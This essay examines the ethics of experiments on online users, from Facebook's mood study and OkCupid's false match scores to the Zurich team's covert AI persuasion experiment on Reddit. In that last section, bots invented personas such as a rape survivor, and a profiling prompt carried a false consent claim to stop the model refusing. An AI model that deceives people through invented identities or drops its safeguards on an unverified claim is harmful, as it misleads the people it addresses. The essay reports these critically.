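| Positive | down 0.1 percentage points (*d* = 0.02) | up 0.04 points (*d* printed as 0.001) |
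| Negative | up 0.06 points (*d* = 0.008) | down 0.07 points (*d* = 0.02) |

People also wrote 3.3% fewer words when the software hid positive posts and 0.3% fewer when it hid negative ones. This may have been the more useful result for a company that depends on its users' posts.

Random assignment makes it very likely that the changed feed caused the main differences, but it is less clear that anyone's mood changed. Kramer and colleagues argue that people were not just copying their friends' words, since those who saw fewer negative posts also wrote more positive ones. But someone whose friends sound glum may hold back good news out of tact. The word list is also crude, because a program that looks for single words would count "I am not happy" as positive. The psychologist John Grohol, quoted in *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment*, thought the researchers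 trusted their tools too much.

### What such small effects mean

Researchers usually plan a study so that it has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size (its power) and only a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. To meet both standards, the true difference must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. With *n* people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference, measured in standard deviations, is √(2/*n*). The smallest difference that the Facebook study could reliably detect was therefore

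2.8 × √(2/155,000) ≈ 0.01 standard deviations.

A laboratory study with 100 people in each group could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4, which is 40 times as large.

By the same formula, one printed effect size looks like a misprint. Kramer and colleagues report a test statistic of 2.71 for the rise in negative words, meaning the difference was 2.71 standard errors. That implies a *d* of about 0.01, ten times the printed figure. For the rise in positive words, they report a p-value below 0.003, but their test statistic of 2.19 corresponds to about 0.03. The evidence for these two crossover effects is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the two main ones.

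The average participant wrote about 200 words that week, so a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the share of positive words means one fewer positive word for every five people. That is about 30,000 words across a group of 155,000, and would be 20 million a week across 100 million similar users. If positive posts do people even a little good, a change too small for anyone to notice could matter for public health, as Kramer and colleagues suggest.

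The result means almost nothing for any one person. If word use is roughly normally distributed, a random user from the group that saw fewer positive posts had about a 50.6% chance of writing a smaller share of positive words than a random user from its control group. With no effect, the chance would be 50%.

A tiny average effect does not show that the experiment harmed no one. If one user in 20 had cut their positive words by two percentage points and the other 19 had not changed, the average would also have fallen by 0.1 points. The paper mentions only one condition for selection, viewing Facebook in English, so users with depression could have been in any of the groups, and nobody was watching for signs that they were getting worse.

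### How the study escaped review

At the time of the study, Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell and Jamie Guillory was his graduate student. Cornell's review board nevertheless concluded that the project was outside its remit, so it did not have to decide whether hiding the posts was acceptable. The university explained that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had seen only the results, so he was not "directly engaged" in research on people.

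This follows the federal test described earlier, which depends mainly on whether researchers intervene with subjects and whether they can access identifiable data. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer, agreed that federal policy did not require Cornell to review the study, according to VentureBeat's *Cornell University*.

But the test makes it easy to overlook who designed the experiment. The published paper credits all three authors with designing the research. *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* reproduces a statement in which Cornell described a smaller role for its researchers, who took part in initial discussions, analysed the results and helped with the writing. If those discussions helped decide which posts to hide, academics shaped an experiment on people that no review board had reviewed. Cornell's wording also changed. Its early statement denied that Hancock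 had access to "any data", but The Cornell Daily Sun's *Facebook Offers Apology Following News Feed Study Involving Cornell Professor* (2014) quotes a version that denies only access to "individual, identifiable data".

The journal, *PNAS*, seems to have received a confusing account. Retraction Watch reported that Susan Fiske, who edited the paper, recalled that the authors claimed in their revision letter to have Cornell's approval on the basis of a "pre-existing dataset". Facebook had created the data by running the experiment, but that phrase suggests data left over from earlier activity.

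In July 2014 *PNAS* published an expression of concern, a formal notice that stops short of a retraction. Its editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the journal requires adherence to the Common Rule, but that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow it and the Rule did not prevent the authors from using Facebook's data. He stood by the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook's methods "may have involved practices that were not fully consistent" with informed consent and the chance to opt out. He did not question the findings, and the correction printed with his notice dealt only with Guillory's affiliation.

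### Whether the terms of service were consent

Kramer and colleagues claimed that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. They argued that the study stayed within that policy because software counted the words in users' posts and no researcher read them.

The main complaint was about manipulation, but the argument addresses only privacy. A user could accept software counting her words and still object to a company hiding her friends' good news to see how she reacts. The statistics blog StatsChat (2014) replied that consent has to be specific and informed, so participants need at least a general idea of what is happening and a clear idea of the risks. Facebook's users had neither. They also could not refuse the study and keep their accounts, which is Grimmelmann's objection to treating terms of service as consent. Social Science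 Space's *On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (2014) also raised doubts about whether the policy's research clause was in force at the time of the experiment.

Agreeing to the policy may have given Facebook legal permission to analyse the data, but it was not informed consent in the sense of the Belmont Report, because users lacked the information they needed to decide whether to take part in the study.

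Facebook could have asked for consent by showing users a notice that it was studying how the choice of posts affects people, then randomising only those who accepted. The comparison would still have been fair, although volunteers may differ from other users and may watch their feeds more closely. Carnegie Mellon University reported that the philosopher Alex John London, who defended the study, thought explicit consent was unnecessary but that Facebook could have obtained it and preferably should have. Facebook apologised in October 2014 and promised changes to its internal review.

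### OkCupid's false match scores

A month after the Facebook story broke, *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014) described tests at OkCupid, the dating site Rudder had co-founded. The site gave each pair of users a "match percentage", and pairs with high scores tended to have longer conversations. Rudder wondered whether this was only because the site had told them they were compatible.

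OkCupid took pairs of users whose real match score was 30% and told them it was 90%. These users sent more first messages and were more likely to reach four messages, the site's measure of a real conversation. The site then told some well-matched pairs that they were a bad match. Results were best when a pair's score was high and the site displayed it accurately, but OkCupid co-founder Christian Rudder concluded that a false high score worked about as well as a true one.

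Rudder took this as a sign that suggestion makes people "actually like each other". A commenter on the post objected that users who trust the site will give a supposed 90% match more of a chance, even when the conversation bores them. A four-message exchange could result from either liking or patience. Rudder also gives no sample size, so readers cannot judge how precise the results are.

Rudder reports no consent and no outside review. Unlike Facebook, OkCupid told users something false about a matter they cared about. Another commenter, who had run psychology experiments, said the site's earlier tests had only shown or hidden things, such as profile text, whereas this one was "just lying to people".

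OkCupid could probably have answered its main question without lying to users. It could have hidden the match score from some of them and checked whether well-matched pairs still talked more than badly matched ones. If they did, the power of suggestion could not be the only reason that pairs with high scores talked more.

Unlike Facebook, OkCupid debriefed people individually, sending them the correct match percentages when the test was over. In an interview with the journalist Todd Zwillich, Rudder said that the site had notified every user who sent a message under a false score (Zwillich and Rudder, *It's Not OK Cupid*). Taken literally, this leaves out anyone who saw a false 30% and didn't write. They were the most likely to have lost something, since critics feared that users would miss a good partner because the site had rated the match as bad.

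### Koko's machine-drafted sympathy

Koko lets people who are struggling ask other users for support. In January 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that it had used GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to help support about 4,000 people. According to Gizmodo, the model drafted replies, and a volunteer could edit, send or reject each one before it reached the recipient. Volunteers who could answer in under a minute may not have changed the drafts much.

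Morris reported that recipients rated messages written with GPT-3's help significantly higher than those people had written alone, and that response times fell by half, according to Ars Technica. He gave a probability below 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference in ratings. But volunteers chose whether to use GPT-3's drafts, and Morris did not describe random assignment. Those who used the drafts may have been more diligent, or may have used them for easier requests, so the ratings do not show that GPT-3 wrote better support.

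It is hard to establish what recipients knew. Morris first wrote that the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped to write them. After critics accused him of experimenting without consent, he told Gizmodo that users had known all along, because Koko explained the feature when they joined and labelled each message "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". If every message carried the label, it is unclear what people learned later. According to *Discord's Kokobot Triggers an Ethics Controversy*, the psychiatrist John Torous argued that Koko had not properly disclosed the experiment to people seeking help.

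Morris said the work was exempt from informed consent because Koko had used no personal information and did not plan to publish a study, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, which found no sign that a review board had approved the work. He also said that everyone must consent to use the service, Canadian Healthcare Technology reported. Not planning to publish may help show that a test is not research under the federal definition, but it does not make research exempt. The exemption for benign interventions requires people to agree to the intervention beforehand, and agreeing to use a support service is not the same thing. An untested change would also be hard to call benign when the recipients were in distress.

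### Invented constituents write to state legislators

Throughout 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell sent 32,398 emails to roughly 7,000 US state legislators. The emails seemed to come from constituents and argued a left-wing or right-wing position on gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health or education. Students wrote some of the emails, and the researchers generated the rest with GPT-3. They gave it a left-wing and a right-wing student letter on each issue and generated 100 new letters for each position on each issue (Blackwood 2023, *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*).

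A program sent each legislator a random mix of AI-written and human-written emails. Legislators answered 15.4% of the AI-written emails and 17.3% of the human-written ones. Assuming an even split between the two kinds, and ignoring that each legislator received several emails, the standard error of the gap is about 0.4 percentage points, so the 1.9-point gap is small but very unlikely to be chance. Response rates were nearly identical on gun control and health policy. Kreps and Kriner write in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that the AI did slightly better on education, though not significantly.

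Kreps and Kriner treat a reply as a sign that the office found the email credible. This is reasonable, but an office may also answer everything politely, so similar response rates don't prove that staff couldn't tell AI letters from human ones. Some AI letters contained telltale errors, such as one from "Rebecca Johnson", who claimed to be a single father. Still, a mix-up in the press suggests that the difference was often hard to see. The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* (2023) prints the openings of two letters on guns, one by a human and one by GPT-3, and labels them the opposite way from Kreps and Kriner.

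No legislator could consent, because asking would have revealed that the constituents were invented. The student letters used the same deception, as did earlier studies in which researchers emailed legislators under false names to test for racial discrimination. AI made such letters cheaper and more varied. At the end, every legislator received a debriefing that explained the study's purpose and the reason for the deception. The accounts by Kreps and Kriner, Cornell, and The New Republic do not mention a review board, though a university study of this kind would normally need approval or a waiver from one.

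The risk to each legislator was small, but the letters took up public employees' time. The response rates imply about 5,300 replies to people who did not exist, which would have taken some 440 hours at five minutes each. The letters could also have misled an office about what voters wanted. The former congressman who wrote The New Republic's article recalls that his briefings before a vote usually included a count of constituents' emails and calls. Even if letters on both sides of an issue balanced out across the country, they might not have done so in a particular office.

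The political scientists Rose McDermott and Peter Hatemi argue that older ethics guidelines do not account for field experiments on huge numbers of people, which were uncommon or impossible before the 1990s. According to Lab Manager's *Researchers*, they want journals, universities and professional associations to adopt new requirements that address harm to whole populations. The people with the most to lose in this experiment may have been real constituents, and a stricter consent rule for legislators would not have helped them.

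### Meyer's defence of company experiments

Meyer argues that critics of the Facebook and OkCupid experiments compared them with the wrong alternative. *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*, by Meyer and Chabris, attributes the outrage to the A/B illusion described earlier. Companies constantly change their products without knowing how the changes will affect people. Facebook was a new way of sharing emotional news, with unknown effects on its users' moods, and OkCupid was sending people on dates before it knew whether its algorithm worked. Hardly anyone demanded consent for either launch. In Meyer's view, a company that tests its practices acts more responsibly than one that guesses, and such testing is sometimes a moral obligation.

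Even people who dislike covert tests should find it hard to prefer launching some changes untested. Suppose a new way of ranking posts raises the share of users who become seriously distressed in a month from 1% to 1.1%. If a company with 100 million users introduces it for everyone, 100,000 more people become distressed each month, and perhaps nobody finds out why. In a test with 155,000 people in each group, about 155 more would become distressed, and the company would have almost an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

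The conclusion depends on three assumptions in the case: that the company measures distress, that it would drop the new ranking if distress rose, and that it would otherwise have imposed the ranking on everyone. Facebook's study only partly fits the last assumption. The News Feed always leaves out many posts, and according to Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, the altered feeds were not much different from what people might see in an ordinary week. But Kramer and colleagues were testing a theory about emotions, and they do not describe a plan to hide cheerful posts from everyone. If there was no such plan, the alternative to the experiment was to leave people's feeds as they were.

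OkCupid's test fits Meyer's argument about the A/B illusion less well. Few users would accept a site that showed everyone false scores, so they are being consistent when they object to it showing false scores to some of them. Meyer can reply that the site was already displaying scores of unproven value. That is a good reason to test the scores, but it does not justify lying about them when the site could have tested them by hiding them.

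Her defence also leaves the question of consent largely open, because showing that a test is better than an untested launch does not show that a secret test is better than an open one. When a company changes a product for everybody, users can notice, compare their experiences and complain. In a covert test, users who sense that something is wrong cannot know that their friends are seeing something different. Grimmelmann objects to the lack of both consent and institutional oversight. A company could provide at least the oversight and still assign users at random.

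Meyer's side has a practical argument against stricter rules. She and other ethicists, including London, warned in *Nature* that misjudging such studies would drive them underground. The public learned about the Facebook and OkCupid experiments only because the people who ran them chose to publish. A company that fears a scandal can stop experimenting or stop publishing, and it loses much less if it only stops publishing. This is a serious objection to rules that apply only when a company publishes its results, but a weaker one to a duty to tell the subjects afterwards, which would apply whether or not the company published.

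## The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had language models argue with people on r/changemyview, a debate forum on Reddit, without telling the users, the forum's moderators or Reddit. Unlike Facebook, OkCupid and Koko, which experimented on users of their own services, the researchers used a platform run by someone else. The university has refused to identify them.

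A user of r/changemyview posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. Every direct reply must challenge at least part of the opinion. If a reply makes the user reconsider, the user awards it a "delta", after the mathematical symbol for change. The forum is useful for studying persuasion because users publicly record whether an argument persuaded them. It has about 3.8 million users and does not allow undisclosed AI-generated content, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025).

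### How the team produced each reply

The researchers described their method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short anonymous draft that they shared with the moderators. The process had six steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with access to web search, screened new posts and dropped any that required knowledge of events after December 2023.
2. A program randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, balancing the groups by topic and by how easy the post was to read.
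3. In one condition only, another language model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. Language models wrote 16 candidate replies.
5. A model acting as judge compared the candidates in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, so 15 comparisons left one winner.
6. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay centred on 15 minutes, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 180.

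The models received only the post in the "generic" condition, and the post plus the guesses about its author in the "personalization" condition. Both conditions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The "community aligned" condition used a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained further on comments that had earned deltas, so that it would learn the forum's style.

Researchers designed this experiment, and AI models delivered the treatment. The models screened the posts, profiled some of the posters, wrote replies and chose the final one. A researcher read each comment before it appeared and could veto it.

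The team tried to launch 34 accounts. Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, so they could still post but other users could not see what they wrote. The remaining 13 posted about 10 to 15 comments a day. This must be their combined rate, because over four months it gives 1,200 to 1,800 comments, and the published totals are in or near that range. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. The draft covers only 1,061 posts, probably because the team wrote it while the experiment was still running.

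### Invented lives

One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape. Another commented "as a Black man" and criticised the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the first press report on the experiment, included these comments.

Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes a prompt from the study's planning documents that ruled out "deception and lying about facts and real events" but let the model make up a persona and share details of its past. This distinction is hard to maintain in an argument, because people use personal experience as evidence. When someone says she has seen the effects of a policy at the shelter where she works, her evidence is false if there is no shelter.

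Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, measured how common such claims were in 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. The account claimed some identity in the first person in 42.9% of them, and 64.7% appealed to personal experience, while only 3.9% cited formal training or expertise. A language model labelled the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed found no systematic errors in the 100 identity labels they checked. The identity claims range from mild ones about politics or nationality to stories of trauma, but all of them were false because a program made them.

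The draft states that a researcher reviewed every comment "to ensure no harmful or unethical content was published". The reviewers approved a comment in which the AI claimed to be a rape survivor and, according to The Decoder, another arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. They had only 10 to 15 comments a day to read, so lack of time is an unlikely explanation. More likely, their standard allowed invented trauma. Human review protects recipients only from content the reviewer considers unacceptable.

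### The three-to-sixfold advantage

The draft's main result is the share of comments that earned a delta. The multiples in the last column can be calculated from the other figures.

| Who wrote the comments | Share earning a delta | 95% confidence interval | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalization | 18.0% | 13–25% | 6.7 |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 6.2 |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 3.3 |
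| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% | 1 |

The intervals are far enough apart to rule out chance as the reason for the gap between AI and humans, but the comparison may still be unfair. The team randomly assigned posts to the three kinds of AI reply, but did not randomize whether a human or an AI would answer. Human users chose which posts to answer, how much effort to make and when to join in. The AI always submitted the best of 16 attempts, usually early in the discussion.

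The researchers anticipated some of these objections. They report that the results held up when they adjusted for how soon each comment appeared after the post. They also compared the AI with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year, and the personalised replies did better than about 99% of them. Among users who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year, the figure was 98%. This answers fairly well the objection that the average human comment is careless. But the experts still chose which posts to reply to. To get a clean comparison, the team could have recruited skilled human debaters and randomly assigned posts to them or to the AI.

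Even that would not have separated the effect of AI from the effect of lying. Willison notes that the study may show only that debaters who are free to invent personal stories beat debaters who stick to the truth, whether human or machine. Some human users presumably lie too, though nobody knows how many. The released archive does not record each comment's condition, so outsiders cannot check whether comments with false biographies earned more deltas than others in the same condition.

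The draft also excludes more than half of the posts the accounts had commented on (583 of 1,061) because they were later deleted. This can bias the result because the deletions came after the AI had replied. If people who are tired of arguing delete their posts more often than people who found the discussion useful, the remaining posts over-represent people inclined to award a delta.

In the worst case, none of the deleted posts would have produced any deltas. The 478 remaining posts produced about 70 if the three groups were about equal in size, so the rate across all 1,061 posts would be 6.6%, or 2.4 times the human rate. The Decoder's totals for the whole experiment give a similar rate of 7.7%, although the 1,783 comments may include some from shadow-banned accounts that nobody could have rewarded. The draft does not explain how the human baseline treats deleted posts, so the true correction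 may be much smaller. Deletion alone probably cannot account for the whole advantage, but it could account for a large part of it.

A delta is also a fairly weak sign of a changed mind. In the draft's example, a poster awards one to a commenter for raising "factors that I previously ignored", which the poster could do while keeping the original opinion. The forum encourages people to be open to persuasion and to show it, so some deltas may be given out of politeness. Nobody asked the posters a month later what they believed, and deltas do not measure the effect on the many people who read a discussion without posting.

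### What the profiling achieved

The personalised replies beat the generic ones by 1.2 percentage points. With about 159 posts in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 4.3 points, so the experiment produced no real evidence that personalisation helped. By the formula used earlier for the Facebook study, it could reliably have detected only a difference of about 12 points or more. The researchers used a model to profile the people who wrote roughly 350 posts, a third of the total, in a test too small to show whether profiling made a modest difference.

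The replies in the forum's own style did worst. They trailed the generic replies by about 2.1 standard errors, just enough to be statistically significant by the conventional threshold.

The draft also warns that AI-powered accounts could "seamlessly blend into online communities", because no user of the forum had raised concerns that the comments came from AI. This is worrying if true of human readers, but Reddit had hidden the output of 62% of the accounts within two weeks. In a statement quoted in Deccan Herald's *University of Zurich scientists made Reddit users AI test subjects*, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said that the company had detected many of the accounts.

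None of these findings has been peer reviewed. The researchers did pre-register the study, meaning they filed a plan in advance, which limits their scope for choosing a flattering analysis afterwards. The evidence is good enough to show that language models earned deltas on a live forum at a rate few regular users match, but the sixfold figure is not a reliable measure of how much more persuasive AI is than people.

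### What the ethics committee reviewed

The draft states that the university's ethics committee approved the study, but the university's account is less favourable to the researchers. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the study in April 2024, about seven months before the first comments appeared. The study was one of four in a project on using AI to reduce polarisation in political discussion, and Swissinfo reports that it was the only one that involved AI bots.

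The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers may have improved their justification, but they did not inform participants before or during the experiment, and they later admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the invented identities also broke Reddit's own rule against deceptive impersonation.

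A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the ethics committee's assessments are not legally binding and that the researchers themselves are responsible for carrying out the project (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers could therefore cite the committee's review in their defence without having followed its recommendations. A US review board, by contrast, could have refused to waive consent.

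The moderators also accused the researchers of switching from the "values-based arguments" that the committee had authorised to unauthorised personalised and fine-tuned ones, Notebookcheck reported. If they are right, the committee assessed a system that responded to what people said, but the team built one that also guessed their ethnicity and politics from their posting history. In its statements to 404 Media and Retraction Watch, the university listed the committee's advice but did not address this accusation. US rules would have required fresh approval for a change of that size, and it is hard to see how advice on the original plan could cover it.

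### The false statement about consent

In the prompt for the profiling model, which 404 Media published, the researchers falsely wrote that the users had consented to the study and donated their data. They told the model that it should therefore not "worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns".

The researchers do not seem to have explained this line publicly. They probably included it because commercial language models sometimes refuse to infer a stranger's ethnicity or politics, and are less likely to refuse when told that the person has consented. If so, the team used a false claim of consent to remove one of the few remaining safeguards against profiling the users. The line also suggests that the researchers knew consent would have made the profiling acceptable, because they told the model that users had given it.

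A model has no good way to check such a claim. The prompt for an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) includes a very similar assurance that the user has signed a waiver accepting that the assistant may lie, and that the user will learn the correct answers afterwards. A researcher without signed waivers could type the same sentence. Training models to ask about consent therefore helps only when the operator is honest or somebody else can verify the answer.

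### The researchers' defence

The researchers argued that "an unaware setting was necessary". Earlier persuasion experiments used paid participants in artificial settings, and people who have agreed to such a study know that someone may be trying to persuade them, unlike the targets of a real influence campaign. The researchers therefore believed that experiments with consent lack ecological validity, meaning they resemble real life too little to show what would happen there. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but said the subject was important enough to justify doing so.

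The researchers also called the forum "an ethical scenario, where people ask for arguments against views they hold", in a message reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. This is a fair point, because people who post on r/changemyview invite strangers to change their minds, whereas Facebook users had not asked the company to hide cheerful posts.

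Users of r/changemyview know that every direct reply is an attempt at persuasion, so they are not a good stand-in for people who don't suspect one. This undercuts the argument about unawareness. The users had agreed to be argued with, but they did not know that the arguments came from a machine, that it had invented the personal experiences it described and may have profiled them, or that researchers were counting the deltas they awarded. They might have objected to any of these.

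The researchers also argued that 10 to 15 comments a day are negligible on a forum that receives about 7,000. This measures the burden on the forum, but the absence of bots from most other discussions does little for a poster who argued about sexual violence with a bot posing as a rape survivor. According to the AI Incident Database's copy of an article in *The Atlantic*, the researchers also claimed that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions", which is difficult to reconcile with the comment about killing disabled people.

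### What the critics objected to

The moderators said they would have refused if the researchers had asked. In their view, the novelty of a field experiment was no excuse, because others had studied the risk of manipulation by language models extensively without using unwilling subjects. One of them, Logan MacGregor, told The Washington Post that the experiment left him feeling violated. He had joined the forum because it seemed "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas". He also thought the researchers were well-meaning and right about the challenge AI poses.

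Reddit's Ben Lee called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, described it as one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. That description is too strong if it invites comparison with the Tuskegee syphilis study. Fiesler is more persuasive when she makes the narrower argument that deceiving people in an online community is not "low risk" and that the reaction on the forum was evidence of harm.

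The university disagreed and told the moderators that the risks, "e.g. trauma etc.", were minimal. The researchers could reply to Fiesler that users were upset by the disclosure, not the comments, which had bothered no one at the time. But they had always planned to disclose the experiment when it ended, as research ethics requires. Distress at finding out was therefore foreseeable, and a fair assessment of the risks should have included it.

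Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell, was more worried about the forum. She asked whether it could still serve its purpose if members could no longer trust that they were arguing with people. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research adds in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) that the bots wronged the marginalised groups they impersonated by misrepresenting them. Individual consent forms would not protect the forum or these groups. Even if all 1,061 authors had signed one, other members would still have read an invented Black man's views on racism and taken them as genuine. Jaidka and Ahmed draw a similar conclusion and suggest that future guidelines may need to require consultation with communities, disclosure of AI authorship and a ban on impersonation in places meant for deliberation.

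Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at the University of Oxford, told The Washington Post that research of high social value can justify deception. She thought the case showed the importance of consulting the communities that researchers want to study.

### What happened afterwards

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment's last comments. The moderators complained to the university and, after more than a month of exchanges, told the forum about the experiment on 26 April. The public outcry came after the experiment had ended, but it stopped the paper from being published.

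Before the disclosure, the university had formally warned the principal investigator but declined to block publication, arguing that blocking it would be disproportionate to the importance of the findings. Within days of the disclosure, the university announced that the researchers had themselves decided not to publish. It also promised an investigation and a stricter review process, in which the ethics committee would coordinate with online communities before experimental studies. The researchers apologised again, Deccan Herald reported.

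Reddit banned the accounts and said on 28 April that it was preparing "formal legal demands" against the university and the team. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that Reddit also refined its automated tools for detecting such accounts. Neither Reddit nor the university appears to have announced the outcome of the legal demands or the investigation.

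The moderators had asked for the results to stay unpublished because publication would encourage others to experiment on communities without consent. That was a reasonable fear, but withholding the results also withheld the data needed to correct the draft's claim that AI is up to six times as persuasive as people. The claim is still circulating because Retraction Watch hosts a copy of the draft. The experiment has also contributed to the scientific literature even though its results were not published, because researchers have analysed the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed treated their 2026 analysis as exempt from ethics review because the comments came from bots and contained no personal information about humans. They argue that ignoring such episodes does not reduce the risk, and their study showed how often the bots invented experiences.

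The Coalition for Independent Technology Research is concerned about the effect on other researchers. It warns that companies have used earlier scandals to justify restricting independent research while continuing to experiment on their own users. It believes companies are probably running many more unethical AI experiments with even less oversight, but gives no figures.

### Whether the experiment had to be secret

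The claim that secrecy was necessary involves two secrets: that the other party is an AI, and that an experiment is taking place. Researchers can keep the first secret from people who have consented to a study, as in the earlier Turing test example.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues, used this approach in four pre-registered experiments. All participants gave informed consent, and an Oxford ethics committee and a board at the UK AI Security Institute approved the research. A program randomly assigned each participant, on arrival, to a human persuader, an AI persuader or an AI that discussed a non-political topic. Participants did not learn whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included debate champions and professional canvassers, and the AI outperformed both. It was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers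 at raising real-money donations.

This design includes the randomized comparison with humans that the Reddit experiment lacked, and a donation is harder to dismiss as politeness than a delta. However, the conversations did not take place in a natural setting. People who agree to set aside time for a conversation in a study may be more open to argument than people scrolling through a forum.

Other researchers have added a proper debriefing. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), paid humans and an AI tried to steer people's answers in a quiz. At the end, the researchers told participants whether their persuader had been human and gave them the correct answer to every question that had one. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that researchers similarly told participants when they had not been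 talking to other humans. The Reddit team could not easily have corrected each false impression, because it had used its accounts to tell different lies to more than a thousand people and an unknown number of readers.

Researchers can also recruit large samples with consent. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had 76,977 participants, all of whom consented, about 160 times the number of posts in the Zurich analysis. A sample that large makes it possible to detect small effects of personalisation that the Reddit experiment would have missed. In a smaller randomised trial by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, which Jaidka and Ahmed summarise, volunteers who debated a personalised AI changed their attitudes more than those who debated humans, and the advantage shrank without personalisation. The Zurich researchers did not need to profile strangers to study the effects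 of personalisation, and their experiment measured them less well than studies with consent did.

Some evidence suggests that the AI's identity matters less than the Zurich team assumed. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which 955 people each discussed a dubious belief they held with GPT-4o. The conversations weakened the beliefs whether or not people recognised their partner as an AI. If that holds for other subjects, researchers could often disclose the AI with little loss of persuasive effect. But the AI in this experiment used evidence to discuss facts, whereas an invented survivor of abuse is persuasive only to readers who believe the survivor is real.

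OpenAI tested how persuasive its models were using a downloaded copy of posts from r/changemyview instead of live users, as the moderators pointed out in their complaint. The models wrote their arguments in a closed setting, and no member of the forum was deceived. With this method, however, the person who held the opinion never sees the reply, so someone else has to judge whether it would have been convincing. That judge can recognise a good argument, but has no opinion at stake and cannot award a delta for a change of mind.

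None of these designs fully answers the researchers' claim, because all of them either let participants know about the experiment or leave out the person being persuaded. Some secrecy is necessary to answer the narrow question of exactly how people behave when they have no idea that an experiment is going on. However, the Zurich team's main result was that AI persuades better than humans do, and experiments with consent could test that more rigorously.

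The team could also have asked for consent while keeping most of the surprise. A commenter on Retraction Watch's report, citing the philosopher Sissela Bok, suggested asking people to agree to a type of deception without revealing the details. The moderators could have announced that some replies over the next six months might come from AI, and the researchers could have replied only to members who had opted in. These volunteers would be more suspicious than usual, at least for the first few weeks, and less typical of the forum. The forum might also have refused, as the moderators say they would have if asked about the experiment that took place. One moderator told Retraction Watch that they are happy to provide data and help to researchers who approach them beforehand, and listed studies the forum had taken part in.

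## AI systems that run live tests on platform users

Some large platforms now use AI systems that invent a change to the product, test it on live users, read the results and choose what to try next, and a person may check only the beginning and end of this process. In the Reddit experiment, by contrast, a researcher could veto each comment before it appeared.

Bird, Barocas and three other Microsoft researchers raised the ethics of such systems in *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016). They wrote that experiments on Facebook had caused controversy, but that the particular risks of "autonomous experimentation" had received too little attention, even though companies were already trying it on a massive scale. They considered the question urgent because such systems were reaching services that large populations depend on, such as transport and healthcare. In their talk, they applied the Belmont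 Report's three principles to users and took justice to mean distributing the risk fairly among them.

*Workshop on the Ethics of Online Experimentation* rejects the distinction a company might draw between testing software and testing people, because even a test meant to improve a technical system deliberately varies what users experience. Its examples include slowing a page down to see how users respond, and algorithms that experiment automatically.

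### Why exploring gives some people the worse option

Suppose a health app has two messages for people who want to stop smoking. After 100 people have seen each message, 12 of those who saw message A have stopped, compared with 8 of those who saw message B. The gap of 4 percentage points is about 0.95 standard errors, so there is roughly a 17% chance that B is the better message. If the app now showed A to everybody, it would collect no more data on B to settle the question.

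One common method, Thompson sampling, shows each option to a share of users equal to the chance that it is the best. Of the next 1,000 people, about 830 would see A and 170 would see B. By the app's estimates, about seven more people (170 × 0.04) would have stopped smoking if all 1,000 had seen A. If both success rates stay the same, the chance that B is better then drops to about 2%, so only about 20 of the following 1,000 people see it.

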